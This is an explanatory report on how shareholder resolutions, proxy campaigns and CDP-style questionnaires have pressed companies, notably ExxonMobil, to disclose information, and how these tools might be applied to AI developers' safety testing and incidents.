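# Shareholder resolutions, proxy campaigns and question lists as tools for AI safety disclosure

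## How investors and campaigners ask companies for information

Investors and campaigners use shareholder resolutions, proxy campaigns and standard questionnaires to press companies to publish information that the law does not require. American activists began using shareholder resolutions on social issues around 1970, to oppose the Vietnam War and apartheid. Pension funds, charities and asset managers have since used all three tools on issues such as climate change and human rights. Some of them now use these tools to ask AI companies how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they do when the results are bad.

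Each tool produces a structured disclosure demand, which is a request that a company publish specified information in a fixed form, so that anyone can record the answer or refusal and compare it with others. A fund manager who asks a chief executive about safety testing in private may well get a frank reply, but nobody else can hear it or check next year's reply against it.

### Three tools and what gives them force

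A shareholder proposal, or resolution, is a request that one shareholder writes and all shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. Few shareholders attend, and most vote by proxy, which means they authorise somebody else, usually a company official, to cast their votes as they instruct. The company sends them a proxy statement that describes what is on the ballot. In the United States, a federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, requires companies to include qualifying proposals in it. Proposals have force because management has to take a position in front of shareholders, and the recorded vote shows how many of them disagree.

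A proxy campaign is an organised effort to win other shareholders' votes, either for a proposal or for or against directors. Campaigners can threaten directors' seats by running rival candidates, which is expensive, or by urging shareholders to vote against the existing directors, which costs much less. Since 1992 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, has let shareholders canvass one another without meeting all of its solicitation rules, provided they do not ask for authority to cast anyone's vote. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, traces both this change and the limits of Rule 14a-8, which governs shareholder proposals. Rule 14a-8 lets companies exclude any proposal that questions a director's competence, so campaigners who want to oppose a director have to do so outside that rule.

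A standard question list is a questionnaire that one organisation sends to many companies in the same form, usually every year. The best-known comes from CDP, a non-profit that asks companies about their emissions and climate risks. Shareholders don't vote on it, and the sender doesn't need to own shares. The pressure on companies comes from a public score, or from a public record that they did not answer, and it works only if investors, customers or journalists care about the score. Unlike shareholder proposals, question lists can reach most privately held companies and the foreign companies listed in New York that US law exempts from the proxy rules.

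Investors often combine these tools with engagement, meaning private talks with the company. A proposal in the drawer makes the talks go faster.

### The AI safety information at issue

Investors and campaigners direct their AI demands mainly at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these companies already publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Many also release a system card with each new model, describing its tests and safeguards. But where no law specifies what these documents must contain, the developer decides, and can практиce selective disclosure by publishing the harmless or flattering part and withholding what matters more. Investors and campaigners repeatedly ask for five kinds of information.

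- Dangerous-capability tests: whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, and what they found.
- Incidents: cases in which a model caused harm or acted against instructions, a safeguard failed, or an outsider got hold of something they should not have, near misses included.
- Models that the developer uses only inside the company. System cards usually come out with a public release, so a model that stays in-house may do months of work before outsiders learn that it exists.
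- Safety staffing and computing power: how many people work on safety, and what share of the company's computing they get.
- Who can stop a release: which person or committee has the authority, whether the board can overrule them, and whether anyone has ever used the power.

Some questions on this list are much riskier to answer than others. A developer can name the person who can stop a release without giving anything away to a competitor. But detailed results from testing whether a model can help make biological weapons might help somebody make one, so the developer has a good reason to withhold some of them. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is withholding them for that reason or to avoid embarrassment.

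### Napalm, apartheid and the origins of the US rule

Rule 14a-8 grew out of the SEC's view, in the late 1930s, that a company misled its shareholders if it solicited their votes without mentioning a proposal it knew somebody would raise at the meeting. In 1942 the agency required companies to include any proposal on a "proper subject" for shareholders. Social questions did not count at first. When a shareholder asked the Greyhound bus company to consider ending segregated seating in the South, SEC staff let the company leave the proposal out. In 1952 the SEC let companies exclude proposals whose main purpose was to promote political, racial, religious or social causes.

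The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of doctors and health workers, tested that exclusion after receiving five shares of Dow Chemical as a gift. In March 1968 it asked Dow to stop selling napalm, the incendiary that US forces were using in Vietnam, to any buyer who would not give reasonable assurance against its use on human beings. Dow said the letter was too late for that year. The next year it refused a revised version on the grounds that the choice of products was ordinary business and that the proposal served a general political cause. The SEC accepted the refusal without saying which ground it relied on. In *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Tamm (1970) sent the case back to the agency for an explanation, and observed that the two exclusions together could keep out practically any proposal as either "too general" or "too specific".

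Dow then printed the proposal in 1971, and less than 3% of voting shareholders supported it. In January 1972, Justice Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, declared the dispute moot, so the appeals court's view never became binding law. The SEC moved toward that view anyway. In 1972 it stopped considering a proposal's purpose and considered instead whether the subject was significantly related to the company's business. In 1976 it said that proposals with significant policy implications would generally not count as ordinary business.

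In May 1971, the same month as the Dow vote, John Hines, the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church, presented a resolution at General Motors' meeting in Detroit asking the company to leave South Africa until apartheid ended. Koonce and Lawton (2024), two members of the church's governing convention, describe it as the first resolution that a religious group brought to a shareholder meeting on ethical grounds. The Harvard Crimson's *Shareholders Reject Campaign GM, Also Defeat South Africa Proposal* reports that it won 1.3% of the vote. A proposal from a separate group of activists, Campaign GM, that the company disclose its policies on minority hiring, pollution and car safety won 2.4%, the highest share among the four social and governance proposals whose results the newspaper listed. Shareholders may have found it easier to vote for information than for withdrawal from a country, but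 the gap is too small to conclude much from it. Other faith organisations joined the church's campaign and formed what became the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, now a network of more than 300 institutional investors.

### One proposal, from filing to refiling

Suppose a small foundation owns shares in a listed AI developer and wants the company to publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests once a year. To file a proposal, it must have held shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) also bars shareholders from pooling their holdings to meet these thresholds, limits each person to one proposal per meeting, and requires the filer to be available to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. Most institutions can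 easily meet the dollar amounts, so the main hurdle is the holding period. The proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words, which is enough to make and justify one request but hardly enough for a questionnaire.

The company's lawyers then look for a reason to leave the proposal off the ballot. The rule gives them thirteen substantive grounds, and they most often invoke ordinary business, which covers day-to-day matters, such as hiring or the choice of suppliers, that shareholders cannot sensibly settle at a meeting. The company can't use this ground if the proposal raises a policy issue significant enough to go beyond such matters, and since February 2025 SEC staff have again asked whether the issue is significant for that particular company. AI safety is plainly significant for an AI developer, but that may not be enough. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Wal-Mart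 exclude a proposal, written with guns in mind, about oversight of the sale of dangerous products. The court reasoned that deciding what to sell is "the essence of a retailer's business". A lawyer for an AI company could try the same argument about deciding which models to release.

The ordinary business exclusion also covers micromanagement, so companies can exclude even proposals on significant issues if the proposals demand "intricate detail" or impose a particular method or timetable. Guidance from 2019, whose approach SEC staff dropped in 2021 and restored in 2025, gives two examples. Staff let one company exclude a request for annual reporting on short-, medium- and long-term greenhouse gas targets aligned with the Paris climate agreement, but did not let another exclude a request for a report on whether and how it planned to cut its contribution to climate change. A foundation that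 names the tests and figures it wants therefore risks exclusion, while one that asks how the company "assesses" dangerous capabilities is safer but may get only generalities. A company that has already published something can also argue that it has "substantially implemented" the request, since staff have looked at whether existing practice meets a proposal's essential objective, not whether it matches the wording.

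The economic relevance exclusion is less of an obstacle at a specialist AI company. It lets a company leave out a proposal about operations that make up less than 5% of its assets, earnings and sales and are not otherwise significantly related to its business. In *Lovenheim v. Iroquois Brands, Ltd*, Judge Gasch (1985) interpreted "otherwise significantly related" broadly and made Iroquois Brands include a proposal on the force-feeding of geese for pâté de foie gras, which brought in $79,000 of the company's $141 million in annual revenue. SEC staff now expect the proponent to show significance where it is not obvious, which could hurt a proposal at a large company with a small AI business.

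Until 2025, companies and proponents could resolve these disputes inexpensively through SEC staff. A company that wanted to omit a proposal had to notify the SEC at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement. It normally attached a no-action request, which asked staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The proponent could reply, but the company had to persuade staff that the exclusion was justified. Staff usually answered in a few sentences. Their answer was not binding, because only a court can decide whether an exclusion is lawful, but both sides mostly treated it as final.

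In November 2025, SEC staff stopped reviewing most requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the coming season and began issuing letters of no objection to any company that asserted a reasonable basis for exclusion. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues argue in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that this put AI proposals at a particular disadvantage, because staff had never issued guidance that fitted them. The petitioners represent investors who use the rule and want the old process back. They concede that many companies included proposals they might have excluded, to avoid being sued. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would abolish the rule.

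If the foundation's proposal survives, the company may offer a deal. In a negotiated withdrawal, the proponent drops the proposal before the vote because the company has agreed to some or all of it. Proponents withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, a record. The Congressional Research Service notes that no regulator oversees these settlements, nobody keeps a central register of them, and many of the terms stay private. This is awkward for a tool meant to produce disclosure, because even when a company makes a real concession, outsiders may have no text they can use to check whether it kept its word.

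If there is no deal, the foundation or its representative must attend the meeting to present the proposal before the vote. Otherwise, the company may exclude the foundation's proposals for the next two calendar years. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) counted 622 proposals at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, in the first half of 2026. Those that reached a vote averaged 24% support, and 30 won a majority. At companies with dual-class shares, which give founders more votes than their economic stake, a proposal may be unable to win a majority even if all other shareholders support it.

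Shareholders can resubmit a losing proposal if it won enough support. A company may refuse a proposal on substantially the same subject if the last vote was within the past three calendar years and support fell below a threshold. That threshold is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three or more times. A proposal that drew 24% every time, the average for 2026, could go to three votes before the company could refuse it.

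### Why an advisory vote can move a board

By one estimate, about 98% of shareholder proposals are precatory, or advisory, so the board may ignore them even if a majority votes in favour. They are written this way because state company law puts directors in charge of running the business, and a proposal ordering them to publish something would usually be invalid.

For decades boards could ignore majority votes on shareholder proposals with few consequences. That changed when large institutions came to own most of the market and began to punish directors. In the late 1990s pension funds campaigned against directors whose companies had disregarded majority votes. In 2000 Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the best-known of the proxy advisers that tell investors how they recommend voting, adopted a similar policy. *ISS Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), a summary by the law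 firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, shows that the policy is still in force. If a board fails to act on a proposal that won a majority the year before, ISS may oppose one director, a committee or the entire board, after considering what the board did and how it explained itself. Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival, expects some response once support passes 30%. One study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004 found that companies carried out more than 40% of them after 2002, nearly double the earlier rate.

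An adviser's opposition is a fairly mild threat to a director. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Staying Alive*, ISS opposed 3% of nominees in uncontested elections in 2026, and those nominees drew 12.6 percentage points less support than the ones it backed. A director who would otherwise have won 90% of the vote would still keep the seat comfortably and suffer mainly embarrassment. The advisers are also becoming less strict with companies that keep proposals off the ballot. ISS has a policy of opposing directors who omit a proposal without an SEC letter, a withdrawal or a court ruling, but Cooley doubted in *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) that ISS would apply the policy uniformly once SEC staff stopped reviewing companies' requests to omit proposals. Glass Lewis has dropped its own version of the policy, according to Paul,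 Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*.

The 40% figure also calls for caution because the proposals that won majorities in those years mostly concerned corporate governance, such as putting every director up for election each year, which a board can grant by changing its own rules. Boards would probably be more resistant to publishing a bad safety result, because competitors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers would see it as well as shareholders.

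Companies sometimes change even after a proposal gets few votes. Campaign GM's first two proposals, in 1970, each got less than 3% of the vote. Within months, General Motors appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees to supervise its environmental and social efforts. A widely publicised campaign was targeting the company at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this the vote itself achieved.

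## ExxonMobil and the demand for a climate risk report

In May 2017 a majority of ExxonMobil's shareholders voted, against the board's advice, for a report on how climate policy would affect the company. The vote followed a British campaign in which the oil companies backed the resolutions. Exxon published a report eight months later. The case is useful for judging what a successful vote achieves, because the request, the company's response and the critics' objections are all public.

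### Aiming for A

CCLA Investment Management, a British fund manager, convened a coalition called Aiming for A in 2011 and 2012. Its members included the largest church investors and a forum of local authority pension funds. The "A" was the top grade for carbon performance given to companies by CDP, which runs a climate questionnaire, and BP had a B.

For the 2015 annual meetings, the coalition and its allies wrote similar resolutions for BP and Shell. They asked each company to add five subjects to its annual reporting: emissions from its own operations, low-carbon research and investment, executive incentives, lobbying on climate policy, and how its oil and gas assets would fare under the scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In one of those scenarios, governments hold warming to two degrees Celsius. BP (2015) printed the filers' description of the resolution as "supportive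 but stretching" in its notice of the meeting, and the board recommended that shareholders vote for it. About 98% of BP's voting shareholders did so in April. At Shell, 98.91% voted in favour, according to Royal Dutch Shell's *Result of Annual General Meeting* (2015).

Such lopsided votes suggest that the request was not very burdensome. BP's board pointed out that the company already published much of what the filers wanted. Yeo (2015), in *Is BP's shareholder resolution really an "activist victory"?*, found that the scenario analysis was the demanding part. Helen Wildsmith of CCLA told Yeo that businesses run such tests constantly and that publishing the results was the harder step. At the same meeting, BP's chairman said the company was not ready to set emissions targets.

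Unlike American advisory resolutions, the British resolutions bind the company until shareholders revoke them. The filers proposed them as special resolutions, which need 75% of the vote and become part of the company's constitution. In April 2026, BP's board asked shareholders to revoke its 2015 resolution and another from 2019, arguing that mandatory reporting rules had largely superseded them. *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C*, published by the international investor network PRI, reproduces the board's argument in full. Only 47.47% of votes supported the board, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026), so the obligation stands.

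In 2016 the campaign won management's backing at Anglo American and Rio Tinto. It also embarrassed some large fund managers, who had supported its resolutions while opposing similar ones elsewhere. Proxy Preview's *The Changing Face of Climate Voting* notes that the managers had no convincing explanation for the difference.

### The votes of 2016 and 2017

The New York State Common Retirement Fund, one of the largest US public pension funds, and the Church of England filed their proposal for a climate risk report at Exxon in December 2015. Exxon asked the SEC for permission to leave it out of the proxy statement, but SEC staff refused in March 2016, saying that Exxon's public disclosures did not appear to "compare favorably with the guidelines of the proposal". On 25 May the proposal won about 38% of the vote. The New York State Comptroller, whose office files the fund's proposals, called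 this a record for a climate resolution at Exxon.

The filers filed again that November. In the resolution printed in ExxonMobil's *2017 proxy statement* (2017), they asked for an annual assessment, starting in 2018, of how new technology and climate policy would affect the company's "full portfolio of reserves and resources through 2040 and beyond". The assessment was to address the financial risks and include a scenario in which governments act to hold warming to two degrees. Exxon could omit proprietary information. The New York fund held 11.6 million shares, about 0.27% of the company, and the co-filers included CalPERS (2017), the Californian public employees' pension fund.

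Exxon's board agreed that testing the portfolio was important and said the company already did so. It said Exxon added an assumed cost of carbon to its forecasts and tested investments against a wide range of prices. The filers objected that investors had never seen how the portfolio performed under a two-degree scenario. They added that BP, ConocoPhillips, Shell and Total had all endorsed that kind of analysis.

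The proposal won 62.1% of the vote on 31 May 2017, with 37.9% against, according to ExxonMobil's *2017 proxy votes summary* (2017). Press reports that day gave a preliminary figure of 62.3%, which many accounts still repeat.

Much of the change came from a few very large shareholders. Vanguard held about 7% of Exxon and BlackRock about 6%, and both had opposed the proposal in 2016, according to The Independent's *Donald Trump's climate change plans rebuffed by Wall Street*. In 2017 both voted for it, which could account for more than half of the 24-point rise. Proxy Preview's *2017 Proxy Season Review* (2018) also lists Fidelity as a first-time supporter. Northern Trust, Exxon's ninth-largest investor, voted in favour too and cited voting guidelines it had updated in 2016.

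Shareholders also objected that Exxon did not let them meet its non-employee directors, and BlackRock had withheld support from two directors over this in 2016, according to Fox Business' *Exxon Shareholders Pressure Company on Climate Risks*. Chevron allowed such meetings and produced a climate report, and the filers of a similar proposal there withdrew it before the vote. Exxon might well have avoided its defeat by talking to shareholders.

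BlackRock and Vanguard each supported only two of roughly 90 climate proposals in 2017, the ones at Exxon and Occidental Petroleum, according to 3BL Media's *Four Mutual Fund Giants Begin to Address Climate Change Risks*. Another proposal on the same Exxon ballot won 38.7% of the vote. It asked for yearly figures on methane leaks, including how often the company checked its sites and what it found. This request was much more specific than the one for a climate risk report, so it was harder to answer with generalities.

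### What Exxon published

The fund refiled its proposal in November 2017 to keep pressure on Exxon. In December the company agreed to report on climate risk. Fortune's *ExxonMobil Gives in to Shareholders on Climate Risk Disclosure* (2017) presents the decision as an attempt to avoid another proxy fight. The fund then withdrew the new proposal, and the New York State Comptroller called the agreement a win for shareholders.

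ExxonMobil's *2018 Energy & Carbon Summary*, published in February 2018, averaged projections from 13 energy models in a study coordinated by Stanford University to estimate energy demand if warming were limited to two degrees. On average, oil demand fell from 95 million barrels a day in 2016 to about 78 million in 2040, while demand for natural gas rose. The model with the lowest oil demand still had the world using 53 million barrels a day in 2040. Exxon estimated that if nobody invested in new supply, the natural decline of existing oil fields would reduce their output to about 17 million barrels a day by 2040, far less than the world would need even in that model.

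Exxon had proved reserves equivalent to about 20 billion barrels of oil and expected to produce more than 90% of them by 2040. It concluded that "these reserves face little risk".

Exxon gave a substantive answer, with assumptions and figures that outsiders could dispute. But it mostly argued about how many barrels the world would buy, and the filers had asked about financial risk. Exxon could sell every barrel and still lose a lot of money if falling demand pushed the price down. On prices, the company wrote only that one outside estimate for a two-degree path fell within the range it used to test investments, without giving that range in the passage.

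There was more uncertainty about the oil and gas that Exxon hoped to develop later and did not yet count as proved, which came to about 71 billion barrels, more than three times the proved reserves. Exxon conceded that some of the costlier projects might never go ahead, but said it was impossible to identify which ones. It did say that less than 5% of the carrying value of its property, plant and equipment came from undeveloped oil that might, in some cases, be unattractive if warming were limited to two degrees.

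Carrying value is roughly what a company has spent on an asset, minus what it has written off. A company has usually spent little on a field it has not developed, so the figure could be tiny even if the field held a lot of oil. It is also easy to misread. In a speech (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2018), Whitehouse took it to mean that climate policy would make no more than 5% of the unproved resources uneconomic, which Exxon had not said.

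Whitehouse had a stronger case against Exxon's choice of scenarios. Exxon had used only those that allow every technology, including large-scale capture and burial of carbon dioxide, which leaves room to burn more oil and gas within the same temperature limit. He also complained that Exxon had ignored the stricter goal of 1.5 degrees. That seems a little unfair as a complaint about compliance, since the resolution had asked about two degrees.

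Fossil fuel finance analysts disagreed about how bad the report was. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis gave its verdict in the title of *ExxonMobil's Climate Risk Report Defective and Unresponsive* (2018). *ExxonMobil's Energy and Carbon Summary is a step in the right direction*, by the think tank Carbon Tracker, was more favourable, though it found the report unclear in several areas. It highlighted the gap between the two-degree scenario and the forecast on which Exxon based its investments. Oil demand grew by 0.8% a year between 2010 and 2040 in Exxon's forecast, but fell by 0.4% a year in the two-degree average. Investors could now compare the two figures, which was perhaps the most useful result of the vote.

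The filers had asked for an annual assessment so that they could follow changes over time. The 2019 edition said that "the substantial majority" of proved reserves were safe, where the earlier report had said "more than 90 percent". *ExxonMobil Report Comparison Table* (2019), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compares the two passages and suggests that Exxon was lowering its expectations. Exxon may only have been editing for style, and a reader cannot tell which. Kathy Mulvey, a campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), complained that Exxon had recycled much of the first report and ignored two major scientific assessments published between the two reports.

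So the vote produced a report, but Exxon chose the scenarios, the measure of loss and the wording from year to year. An AI developer that received an equally general request about dangerous capabilities would have the same freedom.

### Engine No. 1 and the three board seats

In January 2021 Engine No. 1, a new and very small hedge fund, nominated four candidates for Exxon's board. It had spent $35 million on shares, according to *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024), and the campaign cost extra. The shares amounted to roughly 0.02% of the company (ten times the percentage the paper gives). That stake carried almost no votes, so the fund had to persuade large institutional shareholders.

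Its central argument was that no one on a board full of former chief executives had dedicated experience of the energy industry, as Fortune (2021) reported. It also argued that Exxon had performed poorly and had no credible plan for a world cutting emissions. Even shareholders who did not care about climate had reasons to consider these arguments. In 2020 Exxon had issued more new debt than it paid out in dividends and share buybacks, and MSCI's *Drilling Down on the Proxy Vote* treats the company's finances and the board's lack of industry expertise as likely contributors to Exxon's defeat.

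Exxon made concessions before the vote, adding three directors of its own choosing, including a former chief executive of Petronas, the Malaysian state oil company, and announcing a new low-carbon business. BlackRock and State Street still backed the challengers, according to Axios' *Climate activists score a third ExxonMobil board seat* (2021), and Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats. CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* names the new directors as Gregory Goff, who had run an American refining company; Kaisa Hietala, who had run the renewable products business of the Finnish refiner Neste; and Alexander Karsner, a strategist at a laboratory owned by Google's parent company.

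Later that year, Van Wert (2021) wrote in the case study *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* that the vote "may have been a watershed moment in shareholder activism". People still disagree about whether it was one for Exxon. Two years after the vote, Andrew Logan, who covers oil and gas at the investor network Ceres, told Sustainable Investor that the new board had materially changed the company's approach to climate. Logan said that for 20 years Exxon had refused to set even a simple emissions target and had never let its largest investors meet the board, and credited the campaign with changing this.

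The NYU center took the opposite view in May 2024, the month Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources. The deal more than doubled Exxon's production in the Permian Basin, the main US shale oil region. That purchase is hard to reconcile with the idea that three new directors turned Exxon away from oil.

Both accounts can be true, because Logan described how Exxon treated its investors and the center described what the company produced. The center has the better evidence on strategy. The disclosure gains Logan listed are a target, which outsiders can check, and access to directors, which mostly helps the investors who meet them. Exxon had also begun making concessions before the vote, so the threat of losing board seats may have achieved some of what people credit to the new directors.

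### The lawsuit against Arjuna Capital and Follow This

In January 2024 Exxon sued two of its shareholders, the American investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch shareholder group Follow This, over a proposal they had filed for that year's meeting about the company's greenhouse gas emissions. Exxon asked a federal court in Texas to declare that it could leave the proposal out, rather than first asking SEC staff for a no-action letter, as companies usually did. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Suit Targeting Activist Group Arjuna Tossed by Judge* (2024) calls this a novel move and describes it as part of a wider corporate pushback against the SEC's power over proposals.

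The two groups withdrew the proposal, promised not to refile it, and argued that this left the court with nothing to decide. Exxon continued the lawsuit (Cooley PubCo, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, filed a brief asking the court to let the case proceed. On 22 May, Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the claim against Follow This, because the Texas court had no jurisdiction over the Dutch association, but let the claim against Arjuna continue.

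Arjuna then made a much broader promise, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Exxon v. Arjuna Capital LLC* (2024) quotes. It committed, unconditionally and irrevocably, never again to submit a proposal on greenhouse gases or climate change to Exxon's shareholders. On 17 June Pittman dismissed the case as moot. Exxon had tried to keep it going, but S&P Global reported that the judge found theories about what Arjuna's ideological allies might do "conjectural", even if plausible.

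Exxon had more reason to be pleased. It kept the proposal off its ballot and permanently silenced one persistent critic on climate. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the ruling does not prevent Exxon from bringing the claim again. But the court never ruled on whether the company could lawfully exclude the proposal, and the case therefore gave other companies no precedent on that point.

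There is little evidence that the suit deterred anyone else. Follow This still had a climate resolution on Shell's ballot in 2026, according to ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*, though the Texas court had no jurisdiction over Follow This and Shell is a British company. Arjuna's promise covers only climate proposals at Exxon, and the firm has taken proposals about AI to large technology companies. Small American filers that cannot afford a lawsuit have the most to fear, and any that decided not to file would not appear in a count of proposals.

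## The CDP climate questionnaire

CDP, which began in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends a questionnaire to thousands of companies every year, and none of them has to answer. CDP writes the questions, whereas Exxon decided what went into the climate report that its shareholders needed two votes to get.

CDP sent its first questionnaire in 2002 to the world's 500 largest listed companies, on behalf of 35 investors who managed about $4.5 trillion. Fewer than half answered. In 2025 more than 22,100 companies answered the questionnaire, according to CDP's *Letter to the Board* (2026). They included three quarters of the S&P 500 and accounted for nearly two thirds of the value of the world's stock markets.

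### How the request works

Every year banks, insurers, pension funds and asset managers sign a common request. CDP then writes on their behalf to the boards of the companies it has selected, asking them to fill in the questionnaire. In 2026 more than 540 institutions, with over $110 trillion in assets, signed the request, which went to more than 43,000 companies. Companies can also use the system to question their suppliers, and a company that hasn't been asked can volunteer.

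Companies answer online, and most pay a fee to do so. The full questionnaire covers who is responsible for environmental matters, what risks the company sees, its targets and strategy, and its scenario analysis, which the Exxon filers had to fight for. CDP revises the questions each year, but enough stay the same for a reader to compare a company's answers with its competitors' and with its own from earlier years.

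CDP then grades the answers. A company gets a D for disclosing and a C for showing awareness of the problem, and has to show progressively more action for a B or an A. In the 2026 results, 5% of the companies assessed got an A for climate and a quarter got a C or a D, according to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026). CDP bases the grade on what the company writes and does not send inspectors, but it gives credit to companies that hire an outside firm to check their emissions figures.

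Companies that ignore the investors' request get the label "Did not disclose". Until a few years ago they got an F, which was a weak punishment because so many companies shared it. In 2022 more than 29,500 companies received an F for answering inadequately or not at all, according to Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022).

The public also can't always read a company's answers. If a company marks its response as non-public, the investor signatories and any customers who asked for it can read it, but everyone else, including journalists and researchers, sees only the grade. A company answering for the first time can keep even the grade off CDP's website.

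CDP's investor backing has shrunk from more than 740 signatories in 2023 to 640 in 2025 and just over 540 in 2026. The number of companies answering also fell, from 22,777 in 2024 to about 22,100 in 2025, according to ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores*. Over the same period CDP asked far more companies, up from about 15,000 in its 2023 investor request. Dividing one total by the other doesn't give a response rate, because the companies that answered include volunteers and suppliers whose customers asked them.

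In June 2026 the private equity firm Permira agreed to take a majority stake in CDP's core operations. ESG Dive reported that the price was not disclosed and that a new charity, the CDP Foundation, would keep a shareholding and seats on the board. The charity and the company are now formally separate (Holder 2026, *CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities*). The foundation is meant to supply scientific advice on the questions, while the company runs the system and sells the data. CDP says the arrangement will pay for better technology, and it may well. But the company now has owners who expect a return, and it collects fees from the businesses it grades, so it has some reason to avoid questions that would drive those businesses away. Anyone designing a questionnaire for another industry would have to decide who pays for it.

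### Letters to companies that stay silent

CDP also runs a non-disclosure campaign, in which investors write to companies that have ignored earlier requests. According to CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign* (2026), investors who volunteer as "lead participants" pick the companies in March and April and decide whether to ask about climate, forests or water. Other institutions co-sign the letters. The lead participants press the companies to answer from June to October, and CDP tells them the results in November.

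About a fifth of the targeted companies answer. In the 2020 campaign, 206 of 1,025 did, according to CDP Turkey, and in 2023, 317 of 1,590 did. CDP compared the 2023 group with 4,421 companies that the campaign had not targeted and found the targeted ones 2.2 times as likely to disclose, as reported in European Pensions' *Companies twice as likely to publish sustainability data after investor engagement*. That implies that about 9% of the untargeted companies disclosed, compared with 20% of the targeted ones.

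The ratio varied a great deal by subject. Targeted companies were 6.8 times as likely as untargeted ones to answer on forests, but only 14% of them did so, which implies a rate of around 2% among untargeted companies. A large ratio is easier to reach from such a low base.

The overall ratio has been fairly steady. It was 2.3 in 2022, according to *Helping to boost corporate transparency* by the PPF, a British fund that pays the pensions of failed employers' staff. The PPF took part by approaching eight companies in its portfolio, and three answered.

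But the investors chose which companies to write to. An investor with limited time will tend to pick companies in which it holds a large stake, where it already knows somebody, or where it has heard that a first report is on the way. Many of those companies would have been more likely to answer than the rest even without a letter. CDP's comparison counts all of that difference as an effect of the letter, so it probably overstates the effect. A larger sample would not fix this. CDP could measure the letter's effect by asking investors to nominate twice as many companies as they can handle, then choosing at random which ones get a letter.

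There are still reasons to think the letters have an effect. Both groups had already failed to respond to the standard request, so the campaign targets reluctant companies. Some untargeted companies may have answered because they saw competitors being pressed, which would make the measured effect too small. It seems reasonable to believe that a personal approach from shareholders helps, but not to rely much on the "more than twice as likely" figure.

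According to CDP's current campaign page, 1,314 companies disclosed for the first time as part of its 2025 campaign, 918 of them on climate, 306 on forests and 711 on water. But CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign* (2025), published while the campaign was running, gives 1,316 as the number of companies that investors had called on to disclose, with 919 targeted on climate, 307 on forests and 712 on water. It looks very much as though the campaign page reports the companies targeted as companies that disclosed. If about a fifth of them responded, as is usual, the true figure would be about 260.

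### What the answers were worth

Researchers have studied why companies answer the CDP questionnaire, whether the answers are useful, and whether companies that answer later emit less. The evidence is strongest on why companies answer.

Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, tested whether pressure from activists and governments made companies more willing to disclose their climate strategies. They found that a company was more likely to do so if shareholders had filed a resolution against it or against another company in its industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, including on companies outside the threatened industry. This is useful to campaigners with little money, because one resolution can apparently influence companies that never received it. However, another study of American companies found that resolutions had little influence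 on whether companies answered the CDP questionnaire, and that large companies were much more likely to answer than small ones.

The resolutions and the questionnaire therefore seem to support each other, because a company worried by a resolution can respond by completing a questionnaire that already exists.

The best-known assessment of the quality of the answers is *Corporate Responses in an Emerging Climate Regime* (2008), in which Kolk, Levy and Pinkse studied companies' responses to CDP's first rounds. They called the growth in response rates impressive, but concluded that neither the disclosures nor the more detailed carbon accounts were particularly valuable to investors, campaigners or policymakers at that stage. Their central idea is commensuration, which means converting unlike things to a common measure so that people can compare them. They found that CDP had made some technical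 progress on this, but much less on getting people to interpret the numbers the same way or agree on their value.

Two oil companies can both report their emissions in tonnes and still not be comparable, because one may count every joint venture in which it owns a share while the other counts only the sites it operates. Standard-setters have since narrowed such gaps, so the 2008 verdict should not be read as a description of CDP today. But making the answers comparable took years, even though greenhouse gases have an agreed unit. No such unit exists for how dangerous an AI model is, so the answers to a questionnaire for AI developers would at first be harder to compare than CDP's were.

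More recent work is more favorable to the questionnaire. Cohen, Kadach and Ormazabal (2022), in *Why Do Institutional Investors Request Climate-Related Disclosures?*, studied the institutions that sign CDP's request and concluded that they induce companies to disclose, then use the information to encourage them to cut emissions. They found this hard to reconcile with the suspicion that investors sign mainly to look green. Their data covered more than 7,000 public companies in 51 countries, according to IESE, the Spanish business school where two of the three work, and companies that reported their emissions later lowered them. *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors*, which combined a survey of investors with data on what they own, also found that companies with more climate-conscious shareholders disclosed more about their climate risks.

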